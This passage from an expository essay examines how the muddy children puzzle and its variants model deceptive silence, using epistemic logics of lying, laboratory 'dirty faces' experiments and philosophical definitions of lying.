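All the clean children see the same m muddy foreheads and the same s steps, so either all of them reach the false conclusion or none do. If none of the forty betrayed wives shoots on the fortieth night, every trusting wife of a faithful husband shoots him on the forty-first. A single shot on the fortieth night would have kept these wives from inferring that their husbands were unfaithful. Anne could mislead Bill and Cath by herself because she was the only muddy child (m = 1). When several children are muddy, they mislead the others only if all of them stay put, whether by agreement or by chance.

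The result concerns what a clean child can infer while she still trusts the rule. Once she reaches a contradiction, she may guess, and her guess can depend on how many children stayed silent. Suppose ten children are muddy, Cath is clean, and after the tenth round she prefers the explanation with the fewest rule-breakers. If nine of the ten step forward, either one child stayed put or nine stepped forward too soon, so she rightly decides that she is clean. If only one steps forward, either nine children stayed put or one stepped forward too soon, so she wrongly decides that she is muddy. If only two children are muddy and one of them stays put, each explanation needs one rule-breaker, so this method gives her no answer.

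The clean children can also break the rule by staying put, but not until round m+1. By then, if all the muddy children have stepped forward on time, every child knows whether she is muddy. A clean child who stays put can leave the others unsure whether she has followed the reasoning, but she can't mislead them about who is muddy.

### A false step forward

A child can also break the rule by stepping forward when she doesn't know whether she is muddy. In van Ditmarsch's example, Anne and Bill are muddy, and Anne steps forward in round 1. Bill sees mud only on Anne. She could know her own state in round 1 only if she saw no mud, so he concludes that he is clean. In round 2 he steps forward, sincerely but wrongly.

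Cath isn't fooled. She sees mud on both Anne and Bill, so she knows that Anne saw Bill's muddy forehead and couldn't have known in round 1 whether her own was muddy.

Bill's mistake then helps Cath, although van Ditmarsch doesn't take the example this far. If Cath were muddy, Bill would see two muddy foreheads, realise that Anne couldn't have known, and stay put in round 2. When he steps forward, Cath can infer that Anne fooled him and that her own forehead is therefore clean.

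*The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* describes a similar turn. Two players each receive a number and know that the two numbers are consecutive. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne truthfully says that she doesn't know Bill's number, and Bill falsely says that he knows hers. If she believes him, she concludes that he has 1, since with 3 he couldn't have known. She then announces that she knows his number, which van Ditmarsch calls an honest mistake. If she had held 4, she could not have believed Bill's claim, so Bill learns from her announcement that she has 2, and his lie about knowing her number becomes true.

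Children can produce the same false belief in one another while obeying the father's rule. In another variant by Baltag and colleagues, all the muddy children except one secretly tell each other that they are muddy, just before round m−1. With three muddy children, Bill and Cath whisper to each other before round 2. Both then announce that they know, which is true because each has just heard it from the other. Anne, however, expects them to know in round 2 only if she is clean, so she wrongly concludes that she is. Bill and Cath would have obeyed the father's rule by stepping forward at the first request at which they knew, but they violated the assumption that the children exchange no other information about the mud.

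The general condition is similar to the one for silence. When m children are muddy, each muddy child sees m−1 muddy others. If she trusts the rule, she wrongly concludes that she is clean only if all of them step forward in round m−1. With two muddy children, one child falsely stepping forward in round 1 is enough to mislead the other.

A false step in round 1 is easier to detect than silence. A child who sees mud on someone other than Anne, as Cath does when Bill is muddy, can tell that Anne can't yet know her own state. To tell that Anne does know, a child would have to see that everyone except Anne is clean, which means seeing their own forehead too. When Anne alone is muddy and stays put, neither Bill nor Cath can see their own forehead, so of the others, only the father can tell in round 1 that she is breaking the rule.

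## How do logics of lying model this silence?

Public announcement logic allows only true announcements, so it cannot describe what happens when Anne is the only muddy child and stays put. Anne knows that she is muddy, so "nobody knows" is false in world 100, and announcing it would delete the actual world. Describing a lie requires an update that keeps the actual world and gives the listeners a false belief about it.

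### Removing arrows instead of worlds

The usual solution keeps the same worlds and changes which of them people consider possible. Bill has an arrow from one world to another if he would consider the second possible when in the first. He believes whatever is true in every world his arrows reach from the actual world. On the cube, each child's arrows run both ways along the edges, and every world also has an arrow back to itself, because a child who has only true beliefs never rules out the world she is in. Someone with a false belief has ruled out the actual world, so she has no arrow from that world to itself.

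*True Lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2018) calls the new update a believed announcement, because the listeners accept it whether or not it is true. The update keeps every world but removes every arrow to a world where the announcement's content is false. The announcement is truthful if its content is true in the actual world, and a lie otherwise.

Suppose the father takes Bill aside and tells him that he is muddy. There are two worlds, "muddy" and "clean", and at first Bill has arrows from each world to both. Afterwards, only the arrows that lead to "muddy" remain. If Bill is muddy, he now has a true belief, and the modeller could just as well have deleted "clean", since Bill no longer considers it possible. If he is clean, the same arrows remain, but the only arrow from the actual world, "clean", leads to "muddy", so his belief is false.

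Removing arrows and deleting worlds leave the listeners with the same beliefs when an announcement is true. But deleting worlds can't model listeners coming to believe a false announcement, whichever worlds the modeller picks. Any world that survives deletion keeps the arrow that points from it back to itself, so people who had only true beliefs before the announcement would have only true beliefs after it.

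### What a single child's silence announces

With three children, a round has eight possible outcomes, since each child either steps forward or stays put. *Muddy Waters* (van Ditmarsch, 2025) treats these as eight possible announcements, one of which is "nobody knows". In the original puzzle, though not in some variants, the children would learn just as much if they found out only whether anybody had stepped forward.

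Suppose the father has told the children that the world is 000, 100 or 110. Cath is clean in all three, so she always steps forward at once. Anne can't tell 000 from 100. Bill can't tell 100 from 110, but in 000 he would know that he was clean and step forward. So if the world is 100, Bill stays put, and Anne learns from this that she is muddy, even though Cath has stepped forward. Anne would have learned nothing from "somebody knows", because it is true in all three worlds.

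A round is therefore best seen as simultaneous announcements, one from each child. A child who steps forward announces "I know whether I am muddy", and a child who stays put announces "I don't know whether I am muddy".

### Anne's lie in world 100

After the father's remark, with 100 as the actual world, Anne's only arrow leads back to 100. Bill's arrows lead to 100 and 110, and Cath's to 100 and 101.

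Suppose first that a voice from outside the group falsely announces that nobody knows. *On the Logic of Lying*, by van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, describes this kind of lie, in which the speaker need not appear in the model. In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, van Ditmarsch compares such a speaker to the devil, and the speaker in public announcement logic to a benevolent god. The false announcement removes all arrows to 100, 010 and 001. Bill's only remaining arrow leads to 110 and Cath's to 101, so each believes that they are muddy, as they should in this case. But Anne has no arrows left. She believes whatever is true in every world her arrows lead to, and since there are no such worlds, she believes everything, including that she is clean.

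The update has deceived the liar along with everyone else. To prevent this, van Ditmarsch introduces agent announcements, which one member of the group makes to the others. The speaker keeps all her arrows, while each listener keeps only those to worlds where the speaker believes what she is announcing. When Anne announces that she doesn't know, she keeps her arrows, but Bill and Cath lose their arrows to 100, the only one of the seven worlds where she would know.

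| Update in world 100 | Anne considers possible | Bill considers possible | Cath considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | 100, 110 | 100, 101 |
| "Nobody knows", deleting worlds | cannot happen | cannot happen | cannot happen |
| "Nobody knows", as an outsider's lie | nothing | 110 | 101 |
| "I don't know", as Anne's lie | 100 | 110 | 101 |

Bill and Cath also stay put, and their announcements of ignorance are truthful. The modeller has to first fix what each child knows when the request is made, then remove arrows for all three silences together. If Anne's announcement came first, Bill would already believe he was muddy when his turn came, and his "I don't know" would also be a lie.

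Bill's silence also affects what he believes about Anne. He believes that the world is 110, where Anne could rule out 010 only after seeing that he did not step forward. So he believes that she has just learned from him that she is muddy, when in fact she knew this before the round began.

In logics of lying, a listener who trusts the speaker generally believes the same thing after a lie as he would if she had been truthful, but the speaker knows whether she lied. Van Ditmarsch applies this idea to the muddy children puzzle. He argues that a child can lie by not stepping forward when she should, if the rule for stepping forward is common knowledge. This contradicts philosophers who hold that an omission is never a lie.

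### Truthful, lying and bluffing announcements

An outside speaker who knows everything can only tell the truth or lie. A speaker inside the group may also be unsure whether the announcement is true, so van Ditmarsch distinguishes three types of agent announcement. Each has a precondition, which must hold for the speaker to make it. In the table, φ is the content of the announcement and B means "the speaker believes that".

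| Announcement of φ | Precondition | When φ is "I am muddy" | When φ is "I don't know whether I am muddy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Bφ | she believes that she is muddy | she doesn't know |
| Lying | B¬φ | she believes that she is clean | she knows |
| Bluffing | ¬(Bφ ∨ B¬φ) | she has no belief either way | never |

The preconditions concern the speaker's beliefs, which may be false. When Anne's silence misleads Bill and he steps forward in round 2, his announcement that he knows is false but truthful, because he believes it. The effect on listeners is the same in all three rows, because a trusting listener assumes every announcement is truthful.

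A child who calls out "I am muddy!" on a guess is bluffing about mud, but she can't bluff about her own ignorance if she always knows whether she knows. Logicians call this ability introspection and divide it into two principles. If she believes something, she believes that she believes it, and if she doesn't believe something, she believes that she doesn't.

With B in place of K, the content of Anne's silence is ¬(Ba ∨ B¬a), where a again stands for "Anne is muddy".

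- If she has no belief about her forehead, both ¬Ba and ¬B¬a are true. By the second principle, she believes both of these, so she believes the content of her silence. Her silence is truthful.
- If she believes that she is muddy, Ba is true. By the first principle, she believes Ba, so she believes that the content of her silence is false. Her silence is a lie. The same holds if she believes that she is clean.

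A child with introspection always knows whether she is unsure, so whenever she stays put, her silence is either truthful or a lie.

Oddly, by the same reasoning, a child who steps forward on a guess is lying, not bluffing, because although she has no belief about her forehead, she believes that she doesn't know. Van Ditmarsch notices a similar oddity in speech. Someone who is unsure whether it is raining bluffs by saying "It is raining" but lies by saying "I believe it is raining". He would prefer to call both bluffs, and proposes a stricter definition of lying that in effect drops the words "I believe" before classifying the announcement. This doesn't affect Anne's silence, because a claim not to know doesn't begin with "I believe".

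The classification also leaves out any policy behind a child's behaviour. In his history of the puzzle, van Ditmarsch describes bluffing agents more loosely, as those who say whatever they like, true or not. A child who has decided to ignore her father all evening would fit this description. But if she and one other child are muddy, her silence is truthful in round 1 and a lie in round 2 by the preconditions in the table, although she behaves the same way for the same reason in both rounds.

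### The "Lying Children" model

Baltag and colleagues derive the same false belief using algebra instead of arrows. Each person has an appearance map, f, which describes how things look to them. One part of the map applies to situations. In world 100, Bill can't see his own forehead, so his map gives f(100) = 100 ∨ 110, where ∨ means "or". The other part applies to actions and is used to model deception.

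Suppose an action q occurs and someone can't tell which of several actions is happening. If q is among the actions she considers possible, she lacks information but has no false belief about what is happening. Cath is in this position if she can't hear which of two things Anne whispers to Bill. But if q is not among the actions she considers possible, q misinforms her. Baltag and colleagues write this condition as q ≰ f(q), where f(q) is how q appears to her.

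In round L of their "Lying Children" example, the only muddy child, here called Anne, falsely answers "I don't know" and the others honestly answer "No". In the ordinary round H, everybody honestly answers "No". L looks like L to Anne, who knows that she is lying, but it looks like H to every other child. Since H doesn't include L, the condition for misinformation holds for every child except Anne.

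The proof needs two more ideas. The first is the kernel of an action, which is the collection of situations in which the action can't happen. The kernel of H contains every situation in which some child knows that she is muddy. The second is the update inequality, which lets us work out what someone believes after an action by taking the situation as it appeared to her and applying the action as it appeared to her.

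Their Proposition 3.2 is the result mentioned earlier, that every clean child comes to believe he is muddy. The proof for Bill runs as follows.

1. By the update inequality, it is enough to start from the situation as it looks to Bill, apply the father's remark and then L as they look to him, and show that he is muddy in whatever results.
2. The situation looks to him like 100 ∨ 110. The father's remark looks like what it is. L looks like H.
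3. So there are two cases to check, 100 followed by the remark and H, and 110 followed by the remark and H.
4. In 110 Bill is muddy, and neither the remark nor the answers can change who is muddy. The conclusion holds.
5. In 100 Anne knows that she is muddy once the father has spoken, so H can't happen. This case drops out, and only the one in which Bill is muddy remains.

The same steps work for any clean child in a group of any size. The printed statement has a small error. It covers only children numbered from 2 up to the number of muddy children, but there is only one muddy child, so this range is empty.

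Step 5 shows that the error enters when Bill reasons soundly about an action that did not take place, and so eliminates the true world. Van Ditmarsch gets the same effect by drawing arrows between actions as well as between worlds. From the lie, the speaker's arrow leads back to the lie, while each listener's arrow leads only to the truthful announcement.

The lying child answers aloud in this model, but the proof doesn't depend on that. It requires only that the other children mistake L for H and that H can't happen when a muddy child knows her state. Both conditions still hold if Anne stays put under the father's rule and the others trust her.

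### Lies that a listener cannot believe

Now suppose that Anne and Bill are both muddy and only Anne stays put in round 2. Then no world fits both the rule and what Cath has seen.

After the silent first round, the only state Bill considers possible is 110, where Anne knows that she is muddy, so he already believes that "Anne doesn't know" is false. In van Ditmarsch's terms, the statement is unbelievable to him. For Cath, Anne's silence rules out 110, and Bill's stepping forward rules out 111. If both listeners accept everything, they are left with no state they consider possible, so they believe every statement.

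Van Ditmarsch's sceptical listeners avoid this by rejecting any announcement they find unbelievable. This works for Bill, who goes on believing that he and Anne are muddy. It works less well for Cath, whose conclusion depends on what she considers first. If she starts with Bill's step, she accepts it, concludes that the world is 110, and then has to reject Anne's silence. If she starts with Anne's silence, she concludes that the world is 111 and rejects Bill's step, although Bill was truthful. She saw both at once, so the round gives her no reason to start with either.

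A listener who rejects a lie can still learn something from it about the speaker. In the puzzle about consecutive numbers, suppose that Anne has 2, Bill has 3, and Anne opens by falsely saying that she knows Bill's number. Only someone with 0 could know the other number at that point, and Bill thinks that Anne has 2 or 4, so he doesn't believe her. But if she had 2, she would have thought that he might have 1, in which case he might have believed her. If she had 4, she would have known that he had 3 or 5 and would not believe her. Van Ditmarsch remarks informally that this gives Bill a reason to think she has 2. That reason depends on the assumption that Anne wanted Bill to believe her, which the logic cannot express.

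Another kind of listener ranks the possibilities by plausibility and believes what is true in the most plausible ones. When he hears an announcement, he considers it most plausible that the speaker is truthful, less plausible that she is bluffing, and least plausible that she is lying. He reranks the possibilities in that order and breaks ties by how plausible they were before. Unlikely possibilities move down the ranking but do not disappear, so he always has something left to believe.

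After round 1, Bill ranks 110, where Anne was truthful, above 100, where she would have been lying. In round 2 her silence is a lie in both worlds, so he keeps the earlier ranking. He still believes that he is muddy, and he now also believes that Anne has lied. Van Ditmarsch defines this method for one speaker at a time, but Cath could apply it to Anne and Bill together. Anne has lied in 110 and Bill has lied in 111, so Cath can't tell from the ranking whether she is muddy. She does learn that somebody has broken the rule, which she would not have learned by rejecting the whole round.

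A different approach is to let the contradiction stand for a while, using a logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch (2026) do this in *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency*. The idea came from Coup, a card game in which players may lie about their cards and others may challenge them to show one. The models include worlds in which a fact is both true and false. If Bill hears that Cath holds a club and then that she doesn't, such a world remains possible after both announcements, and he can still reason sensibly about everything else. When Cath shows the card, the fact becomes simply true or simply false again. A mirror would likewise settle the question for a child with conflicting evidence about her own forehead.

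Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch point out that this approach can no longer distinguish a lie from an error or a malfunction if the speaker's own beliefs become inconsistent in the contradictory world. They go back to removing arrows to represent a liar who misleads someone else while keeping consistent beliefs.

### What the logics leave out

In all of these logics, an update depends on the content of an announcement and on what people believe. The definitions don't record whether Anne said "No", shook her head or stood still, so the same proof covers the spoken lie and the silent one but can't show that they are the same kind of act. The logicians assumed they were when they chose to represent Anne's staying put as an announcement.

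The logics also leave out intention. Van Ditmarsch starts from the traditional definition, on which a liar says something she believes false and intends the listener to believe it. He keeps the belief but sets the intention aside, much as theories of belief revision leave out how a piece of news came to be acceptable. He models only the result of a successful lie, in which the speaker believes one thing and the listener now believes another. Ågotnes and colleagues note that a logic whose only operators are for belief doesn't represent the intentional side of lying.

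The definitions therefore classify some innocent silences as lies. Suppose that Anne is the only muddy child, knows it, and tries to step forward in round 1, but her boot is stuck. She believes that "I don't know" is false, so the precondition for a lie is met. Bill sees her stay where she is, so he rules out 100, the state in which only Anne is muddy, and wrongly concludes that he is muddy too. Van Ditmarsch acknowledges that his logic can't distinguish one person's lie to another from an event that the two observe differently and neither attributes to the first person.

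Other logics include intention, which is missing here. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014) use separate operators for belief, intention and communication, and they define withholding information separately from lying. With an intention operator, a modeller can at least express the difference between a child who stays put so that Bill will think he is muddy and a child who stays put because she is embarrassed about the mud.

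## What happens when a child might disobey or reason badly?

In the cases so far, the other children have assumed that everyone follows the rule. Moses and colleagues drop this assumption in the reign of Henrietta IV. Under her mother, Henrietta III, undated letters had left some betrayed wives in doubt forever. Henrietta IV introduces a calendar, dates every letter and guarantees delivery within a fixed number of days. She then posts an exact copy of Henrietta I's orders, and a thousand silent nights follow.

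On the thousand and first day, the queen realises what has gone wrong. The wives have lost much of their faith in the monarchy and its orders because of the injustice under her mother. They all still know that the queens tell the truth, and the great majority are obedient, but they are no longer sure that every wife will obey. So the queen sends a second, one-line letter: "There is at least one obedient wife whose husband is unfaithful." The plan succeeds, and her subjects trust the monarchy again.

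From here on, we assume that every letter arrives on the day the queen posts it, so that each night corresponds to one of the father's requests.

### One disobedient wife

According to Moses and colleagues' Proposition 8, if only one wife has been betrayed and she disobeys by sparing her husband, all the other wives are in danger of shooting their faithful husbands on the second night. Similarly, if Anne alone is muddy and does not step forward, Bill and Cath wrongly step forward.

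The wives are merely "in danger" because the outcome depends on what they suspect. A wife who thinks the betrayed wife may have disobeyed has a second explanation for the quiet first night and does not shoot. Similarly, if Bill suspects Anne might disobey, he cannot rule out 100, the world in which only she is muddy, so he stays put in round 2 and avoids the mistake.

### Why nobody acts once disobedience is possible

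The same suspicion stops the children from learning anything true. Suppose Anne and Bill are both muddy and obedient, but neither is sure that the other is obedient. Bill does not step forward in round 1. Either Anne is muddy and he could not yet know his own state, or she is clean and he disobeyed. Anne cannot tell which, so she doesn't know whether she is muddy, and the rule requires her to stay put. Bill is in the same position. Nobody steps forward in round 2 either, and that silence and every later one fit both explanations.

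If Cath is muddy too, Anne sees mud on Bill and Cath. She reasons that if she were clean, those two would never move, for the reason just described. She therefore expects them not to move whether she is muddy or not, and learns nothing when they don't. By induction, the same holds for any larger number of muddy children. The case of letters arriving on unknown days was similar, because silence always had a second explanation there too.

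If at least two husbands were unfaithful under Henrietta IV, no wife disobeyed during the thousand silent nights. None ever knew that her own husband was unfaithful, so none had an order to carry out.

The children would not be helped by knowing that nearly all of them are obedient. Suppose it is common knowledge that at most one child would disobey. If Anne is the only muddy child, she could be the disobedient one, so a silent first round does not rule out 100. The induction starts from a single muddy child, so doubt about whether that child would obey carries over to every larger number of muddy children.

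A step forward is still informative. If Anne is the only muddy child and obeys, she steps forward in round 1, and Bill and Cath correctly conclude that they are clean. Although they doubt whether a child who knows will step forward, they still trust that only a child who knows would do so.

### One obedient muddy child

Henrietta's second letter makes it common knowledge that at least one betrayed wife is obedient. By Theorem 9, all the obedient betrayed wives will then shoot their husbands. In the children's version, the father would add to his opening remark that at least one muddy child will do as he asks. The proof is again by induction on m, the number of muddy children.

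- If there is one muddy child, she sees no mud and knows that she is muddy. She must also be the obedient child the father mentioned, so she steps forward in round 1.
- If Anne and Bill are muddy and Anne is obedient, she reasons that if she were clean, Bill would be the only muddy child. He would then have to be the obedient one and would step forward in round 1. When he doesn't, she concludes that she is muddy and steps forward in round 2. If Bill is obedient, he does the same.
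- Assume that whenever m children are muddy, the obedient ones among them step forward in round m, and suppose that m+1 are muddy. An obedient muddy child sees m muddy foreheads. If she were clean, at least one of those children would step forward in round m. None does, so she concludes that she is muddy and steps forward in round m+1.

Anne can learn from Bill's silence in this way even if he is disobedient, and she doesn't need to know why he stayed put in round 1. She only needs to rule out that she is clean and he disobeyed. The father's guarantee rules this out, because Bill would then be the only muddy child, and no muddy child would be obedient.

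With three muddy children, Anne must also know that Bill has heard the guarantee, because she has to work out what he would conclude from Cath's silence. As with the father's first remark, the children need more levels of this knowledge when more of them are muddy, and a public announcement provides every level.

The guarantee also protects the clean children. A clean child who trusts everyone comes to believe she is muddy only if all the muddy children stay put in round m, which cannot happen if at least one of them obeys. The table shows what Cath concludes when she is clean and sees m muddy children.

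| Who steps forward in round m | If Cath trusts everyone | If Cath trusts only the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| all m muddy children | she is clean, which is true | she is clean, which is true |
| some of them | a contradiction | she is clean, which is true |
| none of them | she is muddy, which is false | she is muddy, but this cannot happen if the guarantee is true |

When Anne and Bill are muddy, only Bill might step forward in round 2. If Cath trusts only the guarantee, and still assumes that nobody steps forward without knowing, she then concludes that she is clean and that Anne has disobeyed, which is more than she would learn if she assumed more about the others.

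The father could give the same assurance by announcing that at least two children are muddy, if it is common knowledge that at most one child is disobedient. At least one muddy child must then be obedient. This is like the silent choir in a computer network, where a process can rely on silence if more processes are silent than could have crashed. Van Ditmarsch likewise connects Henrietta IV's disobedient wives with the study of systems in which up to f of n agents may be faulty.

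A child can mislead the others by staying put only if they trust her, or at least trust that some muddy child will obey. Without that trust, they conclude nothing from the silence, so Anne cannot use it to make Bill believe something false, and an honest child cannot use it to help him learn something true.

### Other reasons for staying put

Van Ditmarsch imagines a disobedient wife who spares her husband and asks him to promise not to do it again. A child may have a less deliberate reason for staying put. Cignarale and Kuznets list perfect reasoning, complete attention and truthfulness among the puzzle's assumptions, and the same silence can result if any of these fails. Suppose only Anne is muddy and she stays put in round 1.

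| Why Anne stays put | Does she know that she is muddy? | Does she break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| She did not hear that somebody is muddy | no | no |
| She has not worked out the answer yet | no | no |
| She was not listening when the father made his request | yes | yes, without noticing |
| She is ashamed of the mud | yes | yes |
| She wants to defy her father or trick the others | yes | yes |

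The rule requires a child to step forward only once she knows the answer, so a slow child who hasn't worked it out doesn't break the rule by staying put. But Bill and Cath see the same thing in all five cases, and if they trust Anne to hear, reason and obey, they make the same mistake each time, whatever she intends. Whether she deceives them may still depend on her intentions.

A trusting clean child is misled only if all the muddy children stay in their places at once, and some of these causes are more likely than others to make that happen. If each of four muddy children independently has a one in ten chance of missing a request, all four miss it one time in ten thousand. Shame is different because it affects only the muddy children and gives each of them the same motive. Van Ditmarsch sees embarrassment as a theme in many versions of the puzzle. The father could point at Alice and tell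 her to wash her face, but by addressing the whole group he lets the muddy children find out for themselves. If the mud is embarrassing enough to keep one muddy child from stepping forward, it may well keep the others from doing so too.

The others can sometimes allow for a cause they know about. If Bill knows that Anne always needs one extra round to think, he can wait until after round 2 to draw a conclusion from her staying put. Cignarale and Kuznets give an example in which a listener works out the cause himself. In their version of the puzzle about consecutive numbers, the first player has 1 and the second has 2. The first player says at once that she knows the other number. This surprises the second player, who thinks she has either 1 or 3. He expects that with 1 she would be unsure whether he has 0 or 2, and with 3 she would be unsure whether he has 2 or 4. He then realises that she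 learned at school to count the natural numbers from 1, so she must have 1, since with 3 she would still be unsure.

Her remark was a strong clue, since few misunderstandings would explain it. Staying put fits every cause in the table, so it is a weaker clue. Moses and colleagues note that if the wives were not perfect reasoners, each would also have to reason about the others' logical abilities. If Anne steps forward a round late, Bill still can't tell from this whether she was slow or wanted to trick him.

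### Dirty faces in the laboratory

Economists have had people play the puzzle for money as the "dirty faces game". The players usually have a label, X or O, instead of a muddy or clean face, and each sees everyone's label except their own.

*Behavior and Learning in the “Dirty Faces” Game* (Weber, 2001) reports the first experiment, with students from two Californian universities. In pairs with one muddy and one clean player, players acted as the logic requires 87% of the time. When both were muddy, each should have learned that they were muddy from the other's inaction in round 1, but only 53% acted accordingly in round 2.

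Chan (2007), in *Iterative Rationality in the Dirty Faces Game*, objected that a player in Weber's game who knew she was muddy could claim the same reward a round later, so her waiting did not show that she was ignorant. Chan and Ralph Bayer make the same objection in *The Dirty Faces Game Revisited*. In terms of the puzzle, Weber's payoffs allowed a player to step forward once she knew she was muddy, but did not require her to.

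Chan therefore reduced all payoffs by a fifth with each round. Ninety students in Adelaide played fourteen games each, in groups of two or three. Each player had a two-thirds chance of being muddy, and earned 100 points for correctly claiming to be muddy but lost 400 for a false claim. The change made little difference. In the two situations Weber had measured, the figures were now 86% and 56%.

Grehl and Tutić (2015), in *Experimental Evidence on Iterated Reasoning in Games*, tested 269 people in Leipzig, in groups of four to six. In each round, each player privately chose to announce "X", "O" or "I don't know my type", and everyone then saw the choices. Players who named their type correctly received a lottery ticket that could win them fifty cents, and the chance of winning fell by five percentage points for each time they had answered "I don't know". Everyone played some games with other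 people and some with a computer algorithm, which they knew was programmed to reason perfectly and to treat them as perfect reasoners too.

The next table shows the share of players who acted as the logic requires, grouped by how many muddy players they saw. The Leipzig figures cover only muddy players.

| | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide, groups of two | 94% | 62% | | |
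| Adelaide, groups of three | 92% | 52% | 55% | |
| Leipzig, playing with people | 78% | 65% | 14% | 8% |
| Leipzig, playing with the algorithm | 95% | 44% | 11% | 5% |

A player who sees no mud needs only the opening announcement, and nearly all players in this position answer correctly. Far fewer succeed when they have to learn from what others did not do. The Adelaide figures probably overstate how well the players reasoned, because a game ended as soon as anyone claimed to be muddy. As Chan points out, a cautious player who would never have worked out the answer then looks the same as one who was waiting for the right round.

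Players may fail because they can't follow the reasoning or because they don't trust the others to follow it. Chan found some evidence of distrust. Group size made no difference to players who saw no mud, but those who saw one muddy player did worse in groups of three than in pairs, perhaps because they had to rely on more people. Grehl and Tutić tested this more directly with the algorithm, which players had no reason to doubt. Players did no better with it than with people, so distrust does not seem to explain their failures.

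Researchers disagree about how far people can reason when they have no cause for distrust. Like Grehl and Tutić, Bayer and Renou (2016), in *Logical Omniscience at the Laboratory*, had each person play with computer players that always gave the logically correct answer. Their participants averaged two to three steps of reasoning, whereas more than two thirds of Grehl and Tutić's players could not reliably get beyond one step with the algorithm. Even the higher estimate falls far short of the forty steps that Henrietta I's subjects needed.

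The table's figure for groups with only one muddy player needs a different explanation. That player has the easiest task in the game, and 95% announced at once that they were muddy when playing with the algorithm, but only 78% did when playing with people. Inexperience can't explain the difference, since those who had already played with the algorithm did no better with people than those who hadn't. Grehl and Tutić suggest that some players wanted to trick the others into wrongly announcing "X" in round 2. Of the 24 players who didn't announce in round 1, all but one announced in round 2, as they would have if they had known all along.

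The trick led 71 of the 92 other players in these games to announce wrongly in round 2 that they were muddy. The player who tried it lowered their own chance of winning fifty cents by only five percentage points. Grehl and Tutić report that in another experiment, with a prize of 75 Australian dollars, every lone muddy player announced. They infer the motive from behaviour, and some of the 24 may just have been slow. But if people make as many honest mistakes with each other as with the algorithm, about three quarters of these delays were deliberate. According to Bayer and Renou, Weber also reported that some participants sabotaged others out of spite.

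The Leipzig tricksters had to select "I don't know my type", so they made a false statement. Lin (2025), in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, used a game closer to the father's rule, in which players could only choose "I'm red" or "wait". The 118 participants played in pairs for up to five rounds. More than 80% of those who saw a clean face chose "I'm red" in round 1. Of those who saw a muddy face and watched the other player wait in round 1, 60.0% chose "I'm red" in round 2.

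Lin had half of the participants choose a complete plan in advance, such as waiting once and then claiming if the game was still going. This doesn't change the logic, but only 22.3% of those who planned to wait in round 1 on seeing a muddy face also planned to claim in round 2. People seem to learn more from a silence they have just observed than from one they have to imagine. Similarly, Grehl and Tutić found that taking longer to decide improved a player's chances only in the round when she could work out the answer.

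### How much a silent round is worth

If players sometimes fail to act, a silent round no longer proves anything, but it can still be good evidence. Lin reports that in the first round, players in the Adelaide pairs who saw a clean face claimed to be muddy 94% of the time and waited the other 6%. Those who saw a muddy face waited 79% of the time, although they should always have waited.

Suppose Bill sees that Anne is muddy, and she waits in round 1. She is about fourteen times as likely to wait if he is muddy as if he is clean, so her waiting raises his chance of being muddy from two-thirds to about 97%. With 100 points to gain and 400 to lose, he should claim if the chance is above 80%. Yet only 62% of the Adelaide players in his position claimed, so many made too little use of the silence.

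The father's rule is stricter, because a child may step forward only if she *knows*. A child who is 97% sure does not know, so she should stay where she is. This is why a small doubt about obedience stops the whole group in Moses and colleagues' story, while players who can act on probabilities may still do well.

With probabilities, silence can also build up as evidence over several rounds. Lin explains the results with a model in which people reason to different depths. Level-0 players choose at random. Level-1 players think everyone else is at level 0, so they claim at once if they see a clean face but learn nothing from another player's waiting. Level-2 players think the others are a mix of levels 0 and 1.

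Suppose Bill is at level 2, sees a muddy face, and thinks at first that he is as likely to be muddy as clean. He also thinks that Anne is equally likely to be at level 0 or level 1, and that at level 0 she would wait half the time in each round. If she waits once, his chance of being muddy rises to 75%. If she keeps waiting, it rises to 83%, 90% and then 94%, because she is less and less likely to be choosing at random. A perfectly trusting child would be certain after the first round.

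In larger groups, the value of a silent round as evidence depends on how many players would have had to fail. Suppose a clean player in Leipzig sees k muddy players, all of whom should announce in round k. If they fail independently at the rates in the table, and always fail by answering "I don't know", then a lone muddy player is silent 22% of the time, and two muddy players are both silent about 12% of the time. Silence is therefore stronger evidence with two muddy players than with one.

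With three muddy players, the reasoning is so hard that each fails 86% of the time, and all three are silent in about 64% of games. A clean player who sees three muddy players would therefore expect a silent third round in most games, and would have little reason to conclude from it that she is muddy too. By staying silent on purpose, the three could mislead her only if she thought they reasoned much better than most people do.

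## Is the silent child lying?

Van Ditmarsch counts Anne's silence as a lie, while many philosophers hold that lying requires making a statement. These views conflict only if staying put in front of the father is not itself a statement, so most of the argument about Anne is about what counts as a statement.

### The traditional definition

Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) starts from the most widely accepted one, which it calls traditional. To lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. There are four conditions:

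- Statement: the liar makes a statement.
- Untruthfulness: she believes that the statement is false, whether or not it is.
- Addressee: she makes the statement to another person.
- Intention to deceive: she intends that person to believe the statement.

A lie does not have to deceive anyone. If Sophie falsely tells Nicole that she got no homework, intending Nicole to believe it, Sophie has lied even if Nicole doesn't believe her.

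A statement requires conventional signs, which get their meaning from how people have settled on using them. Words are the usual example, but Morse code, smoke signals and a nod in answer to a question also qualify. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas likewise counted every sign as a kind of word in *Question 110. Lying*, part of the *Summa Theologiae*, so he held that someone who nods in order to signify something false is lying.

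The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan gave a commonly accepted definition of a statement in 1977. To state a proposition to Bill, Anne must believe that some expression is standardly used in some language to express it. She must also utter that expression intending Bill to believe that she meant to use it in that standard way. A child who recites a Latin sentence without any idea of what it means states nothing, because she doesn't meet the first requirement.

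### The argument that she lies

Suppose only Anne is muddy, and she stays put in round 1 to trick the others. The argument that she is lying has four premises.

1. It is common knowledge among the children that each of them must step forward if she knows whether she is muddy, and stay put if she doesn't.
2. Under this rule, a child who stays put states to the others, "I don't know whether I am muddy."
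3. Anne believes that this is false.
4. She stays put so that Bill and Cath will believe it.

If all four premises are true, Anne meets every condition of the traditional definition of lying. Someone who accepts the definition but denies that she lies has to reject at least one premise.

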